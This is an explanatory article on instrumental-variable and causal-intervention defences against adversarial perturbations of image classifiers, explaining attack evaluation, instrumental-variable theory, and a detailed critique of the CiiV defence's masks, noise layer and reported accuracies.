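# Instrumental-variable and causal-intervention defences against adversarial images

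## Background: adversarial images, confounding and instrumental variables

Instrumental-variable and causal-intervention defences are methods for training image classifiers to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that make a classifier err while a person still sees the same object. These defences are based on the view that a network trained on ordinary images learns patterns that accompany a label but have little to do with the object, and that attackers exploit those patterns. The proposed remedies come from causal inference and econometrics, where researchers have long had to separate causes from correlations. Judging these defences takes some knowledge of how people attack and test classifiers, and of what an instrumental variable can do.

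### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual formal definition. If a classifier labels an image x correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image within a distance ε of x that the classifier labels differently. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, researchers mostly use one of two budgets. Under the l∞ norm, each pixel value may change by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. Under the l2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change can satisfy either budget and exceed the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing every one by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, which exceeds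 the l2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 is within the l2 budget but exceeds the l∞ one.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget. It is an upper bound on accuracy against the strongest possible attack with that budget, since a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that the specified one missed.

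Why should such tiny changes work at all? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to simple addition. Consider a linear unit with n weights of average size m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the output moves by εmn. That total grows with the number of inputs, although no single input has moved by more than ε. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel: with 3,072 weights of equal size, the aligned shift moves the output about 55 times as far as a typical random one. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they are close enough for the same trick, and derived from it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

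x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the training loss, θ the network's weights and y the correct label. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and moves the image back inside the budget after each one.

PGD can miss many adversarial examples. Croce and Hein blamed in particular its fixed step size and the use of the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when a network is extremely confident. One CIFAR-10 defence in their survey had 81.30% accuracy on clean images and 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 40.22% under their full set of attacks. Dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make the gradient usable again. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples exist.

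Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks. Two are variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 deterministic models from published defences, and for 13 of them the gap exceeded 10 percentage points. For randomized classifiers, they averaged 20 gradients before each step of the PGD variants (expectation over transformation) and got lower figures than reported for all nine combinations of model and perturbation budget they tried.

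AutoAttack has since become the common test for defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to score defences and also lists the best known accuracy for each. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covers more than 120 models. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence and did not claim that it was the ultimate attack. An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of a particular defence, may reduce that defence's accuracy further.

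### Adversarial training

Any new defence has to stand comparison with adversarial training, that is, training on perturbed images generated afresh against the current network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer perturbs a batch of images by running PGD against the current network, then performs an ordinary training step on the perturbed images with their correct labels.

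If the loss is small even at the true inner maximum, no allowed perturbation can fool the network. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the guarantee is only as good as the approximation. Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that gradient methods do not miss points with much higher loss.

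Their CIFAR-10 network, trained with seven PGD steps at a budget of 8/255, reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. It also added seven gradient computations to every training step. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a network from the same group and measured a similar accuracy under attack, 44.04%. The most robust defences in their survey were all variations on this kind of training.

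The choice of training perturbation matters. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images with a large budget overfitted to those images and were not robust to PGD. Training with random noise also gives little protection. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%, whereas training with two kinds of random noise of the same maximum size left it at 86.2% and 90.4%. Several causal defences also inject random noise or random masks, and they need some additional mechanism to explain why the randomness should help.

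### Predictive but brittle features

Much of the motivation for the causal defences comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the label well but change under perturbations too small for a person to notice. In one experiment, they perturbed images towards a target class and labelled them with that class, so that a picture of a dog, for example, could carry the label "cat" and look mislabelled to a person. A network trained on these images still classified ordinary test images with some success, so the perturbations must have contained information that is also present in real images of the target class.

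Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are, because truly useful features should also support good representations when a network has nothing else to learn from. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that exploit blind spots of one particular set of weights without using predictive features. If such bugs are common, a defence that removes only misleading features will leave the network partly vulnerable.

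Calling a feature "predictive" means only that it correlates with the label. *Adversarial Visual Robustness by Causal Intervention* (Tang, Tao and Zhang, 2021) makes a causal claim by postulating that non-robust features are confounding effects. In the paper's example, many vertical edges tend to occur together with the digit 1, so a network may learn to count edges instead of recognizing the digit.

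### Confounders and interventions

In a causal graph, nodes are variables and arrows run from each cause to its direct effects. A confounder C of two variables X and Y has arrows into both, X ← C → Y, and so makes them correlated even where neither affects the other. In the textbook example of schooling and earnings, able children and children from well-off families may stay in school longer, and might have earned more anyway. The raw gap in earnings between people with more and less schooling therefore mixes the effect of schooling with the effects of ability and family.

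Conditioning on X = x means looking only at the cases in which X happened to equal x. An intervention, written do(X = x), means setting X to that value from outside, which removes every arrow into X and leaves the rest of the graph alone. When C is the only confounder, the two quantities are

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c)

with the sums running over the values of c. They differ only in the weights. Conditioning weights each value of the confounder by how often it accompanies this x, and so people with long schooling bring their favourable backgrounds along with them. The intervention uses the frequencies of the whole population.

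Back-door adjustment applies the second formula. Researchers measure C, estimate the relation between X and Y within each level of C, and average over the population. Front-door adjustment doesn't require measuring C, but it does require measuring a mediator that carries the whole effect of X on Y and has no other connection with C. Researchers estimate the effect of X on the mediator and of the mediator on Y, then combine the two. A randomized trial avoids confounding by assigning X at random. Tang and colleagues considered all three methods impractical for adversarial images, since nobody can observe the imperceptible patterns that would serve as confounders or mediators, so they used instrumental variables instead.

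### What an instrument has to satisfy

An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable R that meets three conditions: R affects X (relevance), R is not associated with the confounders (independence), and R affects Y only through X (exclusion). Tang and colleagues list only independence and exclusion, but relevance is also necessary because an instrument that does not affect X provides no information about X's effects.

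The best-known application is David Card's (1993) *Using Geographic Variation in College Proximity to Estimate the Return to Schooling*, which used growing up near a college as an instrument for schooling, with earnings as the outcome. Card could check relevance directly, and men from areas with a nearby college did have significantly more education, as well as higher earnings. He had to argue for independence, which requires that living near a college be unrelated to ability or family advantage, and for exclusion, which requires that it not raise earnings by some other route, such as a better local labour market.

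Data on the instrument, the treatment and the outcome generally cannot show whether those two conditions hold, because the conditions involve unmeasured variables. Card found a partial check in that the gains in both education and earnings were concentrated among men with poorly educated parents, who would otherwise have left school early. We would expect this pattern if proximity raised earnings through schooling, whereas a general advantage of college towns should have benefited other men too.

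His estimates of the return to schooling were 25–60% higher than those from ordinary regression. This is surprising if one expects ability to inflate the ordinary estimates. One explanation is that an instrument measures the effect of X only among people whose X it changes. Here those were men from less educated families, whose returns to further schooling may have been unusually high. Another possibility is that the instrument was invalid.

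### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest to see with a made-up case. Let c and r be independent, normally distributed variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x = c + r

y = 2x + 3c

The true effect of x on y is 2. The variable c is a confounder because it appears in both equations, and r is a valid instrument because it affects x, is independent of c, and does not appear in the equation for y.

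Ordinary regression of y on x estimates the slope by dividing their covariance by the variance of x. The variance of x is 2. The covariance is 2 · 2 from the direct effect plus 3 · 1 from the confounder, for a total of 7. The slope is therefore 7/2 = 3.5, and more data will not correct it. Among cases observed at x = 2, c averages 1, so y averages 7. If someone sets x to 2 from outside, c still averages 0, so y averages 4.

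The instrument recovers the right answer as a ratio of covariances:

cov(r, y) / cov(r, x) = 2 / 1 = 2

Because r has no association with c, the term 3c drops out of the numerator. The ratio then measures how far y moves when r moves, per unit of movement in x. Adding r to the regression as another explanatory variable would instead move the estimate further from the truth. Since c = x − r, y equals 5x − 3r exactly, so the regression would return a slope of 5 for x.

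Although 3.5 is the wrong causal slope, the rule 3.5x predicts the observed data better than 2x, with a mean squared error of 4.5 against 9, because x carries information about c. If x is instead set independently of c, with the same spread as before, the error of 3.5x rises to 13.5 while that of 2x stays at 9. Training a network to minimize prediction error therefore favours the analogue of 3.5, and a defence that recovered the analogue of 2 would probably lose some accuracy on ordinary images.

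This depends on r being independent of c. If they instead have covariance k, with both variances still 1, the instrumental-variable estimate is 2 + 3k/(1 + k).

| Covariance of r and c | Ordinary regression | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 3.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 |

At −0.4 the instrumental-variable estimate is 0, which is further from the true effect of 2 than the ordinary regression slope is, and in the opposite direction. The ordinary slope does not reveal the problem, since it stays at 3.5 throughout. A breach of exclusion also biases the estimate. If y were 2x + 3c + r, the ratio would be 3 instead of 2.

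When an instrument has only a weak effect on x, small faults in it cause larger errors. With a covariance of 0.05 between r and c, the original instrument gives an estimate of about 2.14, which most people would accept. If r moves x a tenth as strongly, so that x = c + 0.1r, the same covariance gives an estimate of 3.

### Two-stage least squares and moment conditions

The usual way to run this calculation, especially with several instruments, is two-stage least squares. The first stage regresses x on r and keeps the fitted values, which are the part of x that r explains. The second stage regresses y on those fitted values. In the example, the fitted value is r itself, and the slope of y on r is 2.

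The method fails when the effect is nonlinear. Suppose y = x³ + 3c. Cubing the fitted values and regressing y on the result gives a coefficient of 1.6 instead of the true value of 1, because the average of x³ at a given r is r³ + 3r. Econometricians call this mistake the forbidden regression, and Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, cite it as a reason why two-stage methods give biased estimates with deep networks. A moment condition avoids the problem by restricting the errors, without needing fitted values. It requires a function h such that E[y − h(x) | r] = 0, which means that the part of y that h doesn't explain averages zero at every value of the instrument r. The function x³ satisfies this condition because it leaves 3c unexplained, and r is independent of c. An equivalent requirement is that E[(y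 − h(x)) · g(r)] = 0 for every test function g, which Kim and colleagues turn into a minimax game between two networks. When h is linear and g(r) = r, this equation reduces to the ratio of covariances above.

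## Where the perturbation sits in the causal graph

Using an instrumental variable requires first drawing a causal graph. Papers on causal defences differ on where an adversarial perturbation belongs in that graph. Some treat it as a way of tampering with a confounder, and others as the instrument, the treatment, or an effect of the image and its label. The choice matters because a calculation that removes confounding under one graph may do nothing useful under another.

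### A hidden pattern behind image and label

In CiiV (Causal intervention by instrumental Variable), the defence of Tang and colleagues, the image X affects the label Y, and a hidden pattern C affects both. Their example is a dog on grass. Grass often accompanies dogs, but it also appears in other outdoor pictures and is absent from indoor pictures of dogs. A network that only observes such pictures fails to separate dogs from grass, and its internal feature for "dog" comes to depend partly on grass. An attacker can then make the dog feature collapse by slightly altering the texture of the grass. The perturbation is a later change to the traces that C left in the image and does not cause anything in the training data.

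Hua, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, drew nearly the same graph for their defence, CausalIB, with "style" S in place of C. They took the graph from outside knowledge, since they saw no way of learning one from data as complex as images, and they simply assumed that style is the non-robust part of an image and content the robust part. In linear form, their graph is

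x = w_sx · s + u_x

y = w_xy · x + w_sy · s + u_y

where the u terms are independent noise. The aim is to learn w_xy without interference from w_sy.

Hua and colleagues define Y as the prediction, which makes the arrow from style to Y hard to justify. A trained network receives only pixels, so style can affect its prediction only through the image. The arrow makes more sense if Y is the label in the training data.

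The two groups also differ on what an attacker can change. Hua and colleagues list backgrounds, viewing angles and colours among the things that adversaries manipulate, but a perturbation budget of 8/255 is too small to replace a background or change the viewing angle. Tang and colleagues restrict C to fragile patterns. They point out that a keyboard often appears next to a monitor and so can confound the recognition of monitors, but an attacker may not create or erase a keyboard.

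### The attack as a confounding effect

Tang and colleagues turn this account into a formal definition. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, within the budget, that maximizes

P(Y | X = x + δ) − P(Y | do(X = x + δ))

on condition that the causal term, the one containing do, keeps the value it had for the original image. The formula is easiest to follow if Y stands for a wrong label that the attacker wants. Suppose that a picture of a dog has a probability of 0.02 of being a cat on either measure. If a perturbation raises the observational probability to 0.90 and the causal one stays at 0.02, the confounding effect has gone from 0 to 0.88. (These numbers are invented.)

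If the causal term is constant, as the condition requires, maximizing the difference is the same as maximizing P(Y | X = x + δ). An ordinary targeted attack already tries to do this with the network's output, so the definition doesn't produce a new kind of attack. It also attributes the attack's whole success to confounding by assumption, without measuring how much confounding there was.

The condition assumes that no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. This seems reasonable for photographs at 8/255, but setting a budget does not guarantee it. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a study in which norm-bounded changes led people to classify images differently, so the causal term did change for those images. Networks that better resisted ordinary adversarial examples also tended to agree with people less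 often on these images, presumably because they had learned to ignore changes that mattered. The condition therefore has to be checked for each dataset and budget.

It is also unclear what P(Y | X) refers to. If it describes the labels that go with images in the world, then data provide little evidence about its value at x + δ, because images with optimized perturbations rarely occur naturally. A network's prediction there is an extrapolation, and it may be wrong for reasons unrelated to confounders. If P(Y | X) is instead the network's output, the formula covers every adversarial example, including the "adversarial bugs" that exploit flaws in one set of weights. Calling these bugs confounding stretches the term. The do-operator doesn't help with this second reading, since a network gives the same output for the same pixels whether someone set them or observed them.

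### Instrument, treatment or effect

Kim and colleagues gave the perturbation a different role in CAFE (Causal Features). They run a clean image and its perturbed version through a network, subtract one set of intermediate features from the other, and use the difference as the instrument. The treatment is the full set of adversarial features, and the outcome is a set of "causal features" that support the correct label. They justify this instrument by arguing that the feature change, without the natural features, carries no information relevant to the prediction.

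They also choose unusual confounders. Their candidates are competing explanations of adversarial examples: excessive linearity, statistical fluctuations, frequency information and non-robust features. Some of these fit the role badly. Linearity, taken as a property of the whole network, is the same for every image, so it cannot make two other variables correlated. Non-robust features are a better candidate because they vary from image to image.

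Lee, Kim and Ro moved the perturbation again in another 2023 paper, *Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerability through Causal Parameter Estimation by Adversarial Double Machine Learning*, which makes it the treatment. In their comparison to a drug study, the perturbation corresponds to the dose, the network's prediction to the change in blood pressure, and the clean image to the patient's characteristics. Only perturbations that make the network err count as treatments. This defence, ADML (Adversarial Double Machine Learning), needs no instrument because the variable that affects both treatment and outcome is the clean image, which the trainer already has.

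A fourth arrangement comes from Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *CausalAdv*. They divide the causes of an image into content and style, assume that the two are independent, and let only content affect the label. The perturbation E is an effect:

E := M(X, Y, θ, U)

M is the attacker's procedure, θ is the network's weights, and U is other factors, such as the random starting point of PGD. Intervening to set the perturbation E to zero gives natural data, and replacing M with a procedure that maximizes the network's loss gives adversarial data. Removing θ from the causes of E describes an attacker who cannot see the network, and removing the image X describes a single universal perturbation for all images.

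Style and label have no common cause in this graph and become correlated only once the image is known. For example, if x = content + style and we know x is 2, then content must be 2 − style, even though the two were independent before we knew x. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker with a small budget cannot change style itself but can change the correlation between style and label for a given image. They propose aligning the natural and adversarial distributions, and acknowledge that this is close to existing forms of adversarial training.

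| Method | Common cause | Role of the perturbation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiiV | Hidden pattern | Tampers with traces of the pattern | Label |
| CausalIB | Style | Tampers with traces of style | Prediction |
| CAFE | Unknown; competing explanations are candidates | Its effect on features is the instrument | Causal features |
| ADML | Clean image | Treatment | Prediction |
| CausalAdv | Content | Effect of image, label and weights | Label |

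The last row poses a problem for CiiV. In *CausalAdv*'s graph, the common cause of image and label is the content, which is what a classifier should use. No arrow runs from the image to the label, so intervening on the image does not change the label, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the overall frequency of each class. On CIFAR-10 that is 10% for every class and every image, so a classifier that learned this quantity perfectly would do no better than chance.

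*Treatment Learning Causal Transformer for Noisy Image Classification* (2023) also makes the concept, such as "cat", the hidden confounder, and makes the presence or absence of noise a binary treatment. In *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the label is a cause of the image, along with the perturbation and all other factors. There too, we would learn nothing about the label by setting the image.

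The direction of the arrow between image and label depends on how the data were produced. If annotators label a finished photograph, the image causes the label. If a photographer sets out to take a picture of a cat, the class comes before the image. Good predictions can't show which direction is right, because different causal models can generate the same statistical model for recognizing patterns, as *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) notes. The paper also points out that specifying a causal model includes specifying which interventions it allows. For a defence, these should include whatever an attacker can do to the pixels, but none of the graphs above has a set of allowed interventions that was derived from the data.

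A perturbation can also be the defender's own intervention, which has little in common with an attack on an image beyond the name. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) alters a network's logits during training to break the path through a confounder, and uses a separate dataset that incorporates human causal knowledge to decide how to alter them.

### Is the perturbation itself a confounder?

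Strictly speaking, a test-time perturbation is not a confounder of image and label, because a confounder has to cause both. The perturbation changes the image but not the true label, since a person still sees the same object. If anything, the label influences the perturbation, because an attacker usually uses the correct label to compute it, as in Zhang and colleagues' equation for E. Tang and colleagues come close to calling the perturbation a confounder when they describe one of their datasets as a demonstration that confounding effects and adversarial perturbations are equivalent.

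If someone adds the same faint pattern to every training image of a class, a network may learn the pattern instead of the object. Adding the pattern creates a spurious association before training, whereas a test-time attacker has to work with whatever the network has already learned.

Tang and colleagues would probably answer that C is the confounder and that the perturbation only exploits it. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) takes this view of text classifiers, stating that a confounder creates a correlation between input and label during training, and that this correlation becomes useless or harmful once an attack can manipulate the confounder. Tang and colleagues could add that people collect images in ways that tie objects to their surroundings. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) uses data collection to explain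 how context becomes a common cause of image and label.

This reply answers the literal objection, and it is convincing for grass behind dogs. It is less convincing for patterns that nobody can see. Differences between cameras or compression settings might link such patterns to classes, but the object itself may produce many of them. The vertical edges in a handwritten 1, for example, exist because somebody drew a vertical stroke, and they predict the label without any third factor. A network that relies on such edges may be just as easy to fool, but there would be no confounding for an instrument to remove. Since a feature can be brittle without being confounded, the causal account of adversarial examples needs evidence that most brittle features are confounded.

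### The Confounded-Toy dataset

Tang and colleagues built the Confounded-Toy dataset to show the connection directly. It contains 64 × 64 colour images of triangles, squares and circles, with 10,000 for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing. The shape always matches the class. Each image also contains 4 × 4 pixel blocks of colour. Each block has an 80% chance of being the colour assigned to the image's class (blue for triangles, green for squares and red for circles) and a 10% chance of being each of the other two colours.

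Colours alone predict the class well. Suppose an image has four blue blocks and one green block, the classes are equally common, and the colours are drawn independently. Each blue block makes a triangle eight times as likely relative to a square, and each green block does the reverse, so the colours favour a triangle by 512 to 1. Recolouring two of the blue blocks green makes the colours favour a square by 8 to 1. An attacker can therefore fool a network that relies on colour without changing the shape.

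Tang and colleagues ran PGD with an l∞ budget of 128/255 against an ordinary network and against one trained with CiiV's random masks and regularizing loss. On the ordinary network, the attack turned the blocks in triangle and circle images green and whole square images red, in each case shifting the colour towards one usual for a wrong class. The shapes barely changed. On the CiiV network, the attack deformed the shapes and left the overall colours largely unchanged.

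The contrast is striking, but the evidence consists of example pictures, with no count of how often an attack altered colours or shapes. The budget is also 16 times the usual 8/255. Tang and colleagues chose it for a sensible reason, to make every attack succeed and see which pattern was responsible. But a change of half the pixel range is plainly visible, and the theory is about patterns too faint to notice. At 8/255, a pure blue block could move only about 3% of the way towards green, and a person would still call it blue.

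The dataset's spurious pattern is also built in, so experiments on it can show that attackers exploit such a pattern when it exists, but not that natural photographs contain enough of them to explain their adversarial examples. Even here, the formal definition fits poorly. Because shape completely determines the class, the correct P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) both ignore colour, and the confounding effect calculated from the data distribution is zero for every recoloured image. The ordinary network must have relied on colours for some other reason, perhaps because they were easier to learn. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* also mentions this tendency for non-causal features in general.

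Size could also explain CiiV's behaviour. A 4 × 4 block covers about 0.4% of the image, so random masks probably disrupt it more than they disrupt a large triangle. A network trained with masks might therefore rely on shapes because they are large, whether or not they are causal. One could test this by reversing the roles, so that small blocks determine the class and large shapes match it only 80% of the time. If CiiV removes confounding, attacks on it should then alter the blocks. If they still deformed the shapes, that would suggest that masking favours large patterns over small ones.

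## Random retinal masks as the instrument: CiiV

CiiV needs an instrument that the defender can vary at will, and Tang and colleagues modelled theirs on the human retina. Photoreceptors are densest near the centre of the retina and sparser towards its edge, so a person samples one part of a scene more closely than the rest, and eye movements keep changing which part. Tang and colleagues conjecture that this uneven sampling is why people ignore the predictive but fragile patterns that networks learn. In CiiV, a random mask simulates a single glance. A stripe or a patch of texture should then reach the network only as random fragments, which Tang's team expects to be unlearnable.

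In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Banburski, Pant and Poggio (2020) had already investigated non-uniform sampling in the primate retina and receptive fields of several sizes as possible sources of robustness. Tang and colleagues added the claim that such sampling amounts to a causal intervention.

The CiiV paper appeared in June 2021 and was revised that October, with a different loss and higher accuracies. The computer science bibliography dblp lists it as a preprint. The accuracies in both versions are the team's own measurements.

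### From image to mask

A mask has one of nine possible centres, which lie at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6 of the image's width and height. For a pixel at distance d from the centre, the rule is

keep the pixel if g(d) + u > 0.9

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and g is a function that falls with distance. All other pixels become zero. The default function is

g(d) = ((D − d + 10) / (D + 10))^0.3

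with D the distance from the centre to the farthest pixel. Since u is uniform, the probability of keeping a pixel is g(d) + 0.1, up to a maximum of 1.

For a central mask on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image, the farthest corner is about 22.6 pixels from the centre, so g falls from 1 at the centre to (10/32.6)^0.3, or about 0.70, at that corner. The mask keeps every pixel within 9.7 pixels of the centre, because g is above 0.9 there. It keeps a pixel with probability 0.92 in the middle of an edge and 0.80 at the corner, and keeps about 95% of the pixels overall. A mask centred near one corner keeps a pixel at the opposite corner with a lower probability, about 0.73, but also keeps roughly 95% overall.

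This mask is very light. On average, a one-pixel horizontal line loses about half a pixel across the middle of the image and about four of its 32 pixels along the top edge. A person would still see a line, and a network could very probably learn to recognise one. The mask also cannot protect the network by deleting the attack, since about 95% of the perturbed pixels remain. *SAFER-AiD* (2025) describes a later defence that also imitates foveal vision but does remove many perturbed pixels, by sampling the periphery sparsely. It then reconstructs the missing parts from what a model has learned about clean images and passes the result to a classifier.

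Tang and colleagues replaced the default g with two simpler functions, 1 − d/100 and 2.5/(0.5√d), and found that robustness barely changed. They concluded that CiiV is insensitive to the exact shape of the mask as long as the sampling thins out smoothly from the centre. The formulas as printed allow a less favourable interpretation. The second simplifies to 5/√d, which stays above 0.9 within 30 pixels of the centre. With this function, five of the nine masks remove nothing from a CIFAR-10 image, and the four near the corners remove about one pixel in 1,024 on average.

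| Central mask, 32 × 32 image | Default g | 1 − d/100 | 5/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of keeping a pixel, middle of an edge | 92% | 94% | 100% |
| Probability of keeping a pixel, corner | 80% | 87% | 100% |
| Pixels kept on average | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy | 75.00% | 74.77% | 75.22% |
| Accuracy under 20-step PGD | 38.03% | 37.96% | 37.20% |

The keep rates are calculated from the printed formulas, and the accuracies come from the June version of the paper. If the team ran the functions as printed, a network whose masks remove almost nothing was less than one percentage point worse under PGD than a network with the default masks. In that case, most of the measured robustness must come from another part of CiiV.

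### Exposure noise

The likeliest candidate is a second source of randomness, which Tang and colleagues compare to a camera's exposure time. Their layer replaces each pixel value with two outputs, modelled on the ON and OFF cells of the retina, which respond to light and to dark. For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the June version amounts to

ON = share of N draws in which x + ε > 0

OFF = share of N draws in which ε′ > x

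where ε is uniform between −0.9 and 0.9, and ε′ is uniform between 0.1 and 1.9. Their formula divides x + ε by its own magnitude, which leaves only the sign, and then sets negative values to zero. The October version retains the noise width, 0.9, and the number of draws, N, as settings.

With the default of three draws, each output can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A black pixel switches ON in half of the draws, a mid-grey one in 78% and a white one in all of them. The mask then keeps or deletes this coarse random estimate of the pixel value, so the network never receives the value itself.

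A change of 8/255 shifts the probability of an ON response by only 1.7 percentage points, which is about 7% of the noise in a single mid-grey pixel's ON output (standard deviation 0.24). But when a linear unit sums 3,072 mid-grey values with equal weights, independent noise largely cancels. The total shift from an aligned attack is then about four times the standard deviation of the summed noise, so the unit would still register it clearly.

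This assumes that every pixel value gets its own draw. If all pixels shared the same three draws, the noise would not cancel in this example, and the total shift would remain at 7% of it. The formula has no pixel index on ε, so either reading is possible. The difference matters for both attacks and the network, because a shared draw gives a few random brightness thresholds for the whole image, while separate draws give something closer to film grain.

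Tang and colleagues describe the sampling layer as fully differentiable and CiiV as "guaranteed not to suffer from gradient obfuscation". This is too strong. The output of each draw is a step from 0 to 1, so its true slope is zero almost everywhere. To get a usable gradient, they treat the magnitude in the denominator as a constant during the backward pass. An ON response then has a slope of 1/|x + ε|, which is 2 when x + ε is 0.5 and 100 when it is 0.01. The average output, however, rises with x at a steady rate of about 0.56, except for the very brightest pixels. The layer's gradient does give an attacker a signal, but it is a noisy substitute for the slope of the average output. Experiments are needed to show whether such an attack is strong enough, because the design can't guarantee it.

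### Averaging over masks and the consistency loss

In the linear case, dividing the instrument's effect on y by its effect on x gives the causal effect. Tang and colleagues carry this over to images by treating the network, with the mask layer in front, as the path from instrument to prediction. They then need an operation corresponding to the division, and call averaging over masks "an intuitive implementation" of it. The resulting estimate is

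P(Y | do(X = x)) ≈ average over masks r of the network's prediction for x under r

They present this as an approximation and do not derive it from the three instrument conditions.

A nonlinear network may give very different outputs under different masks, which would make an average over a few masks unreliable. The June version therefore adds a loss that reduces this variation. The loss is the sum of the absolute differences between the features for each mask, taken just before the final linear layer, and their average over all masks.

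The October version replaces this with a comparison of pairs. Let x_i and x_j be the same image under two masks with coverages α_i and α_j, and let Y be the feature vector. The loss for the pair is

|α_j · Y(x_i) − α_i · Y(x_j)|

It is zero when features grow in proportion to coverage. If Y(x_i) = α_i · F and Y(x_j) = α_j · F for some common vector F, both terms equal α_i · α_j · F. The network should draw evidence evenly from the whole image, so that no small patch can greatly change the result. Tang and colleagues describe this as learning features that respond linearly to spatial interpolation.

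If coverage means the fraction of pixels kept, this refinement makes almost no difference with the default masks. For example, if two masks keep 95% and 94% of the pixels, a feature with a value of 2.00 under the first should be 1.98 under the second. The loss therefore comes close to requiring the same features under every mask, as the June version did. Training for consistent outputs under random changes is a familiar kind of regularization that doesn't require a causal graph.

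The network can also reduce this loss without becoming more consistent. If it halves all its features and doubles the weights of the final layer, its predictions stay the same and the consistency loss falls by half. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, discourages this but does not prevent it.

The full training loss is cross-entropy on the masked images plus β times the consistency loss. In the October experiments, β starts at 0.1 and grows tenfold at epochs 25, 50 and 75 of 110, reaching 100 for the last third of training. The network learns to classify before the consistency loss dominates.

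On CIFAR-100, which has similar images to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, raising β lowered clean accuracy but increased robustness. A starting value of 0.01 gave 59.85% clean accuracy and 20.85% accuracy under AutoAttack with the 8/255 budget. The default of 0.1 gave 58.88% and 23.05%, and 1.0 gave 55.26% and 25.02%. Using squared instead of absolute differences lowered both accuracies by about a point. Choosing the mask centres completely at random, instead of from the nine fixed positions, made almost no difference. Without the consistency loss, the masks still gave some robustness, but less.

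The number of masks is less clear. In June, Tang and colleagues used 15 per image for both training and testing. Training with only two lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 38.03% to 36.30%. Testing with one mask instead of 15 lowered accuracy under the same attack only to 37.78%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by about two points. In October, they reported CIFAR-100 accuracy under AutoAttack of 21.03% with two masks and 22.61% with five, but did not state how many masks the default setting uses in each training step or how the network combines them at test time. These details matter for attacks on CiiV because a gradient from one random mask is noisier than an average over 15.

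### Accuracy under attack

The main experiments in the October version use ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network. The perturbation limit is 8/255 for l∞ attacks and 0.5 for the l2 version of AutoAttack. PGD takes ten steps of 2/255. The baselines include adversarial training with the same ten-step PGD, and randomized smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to several copies of an image and combines the predictions.

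| CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack l∞ | AutoAttack l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 83.44% | 47.06% | 40.10% | 75.02% |
| CiiV | 86.89% | 50.75% | 43.23% | 82.48% |
| PGD adversarial training | 83.94% | 47.19% | 43.18% | 55.46% |
| CiiV + mixup | 87.14% | 53.49% | 47.24% | 81.97% |
| CiiV + RandAug | 89.12% | 55.01% | 47.14% | 83.77% |
| CiiV + PGD adversarial training | 81.35% | 59.72% | 54.21% | 78.97% |

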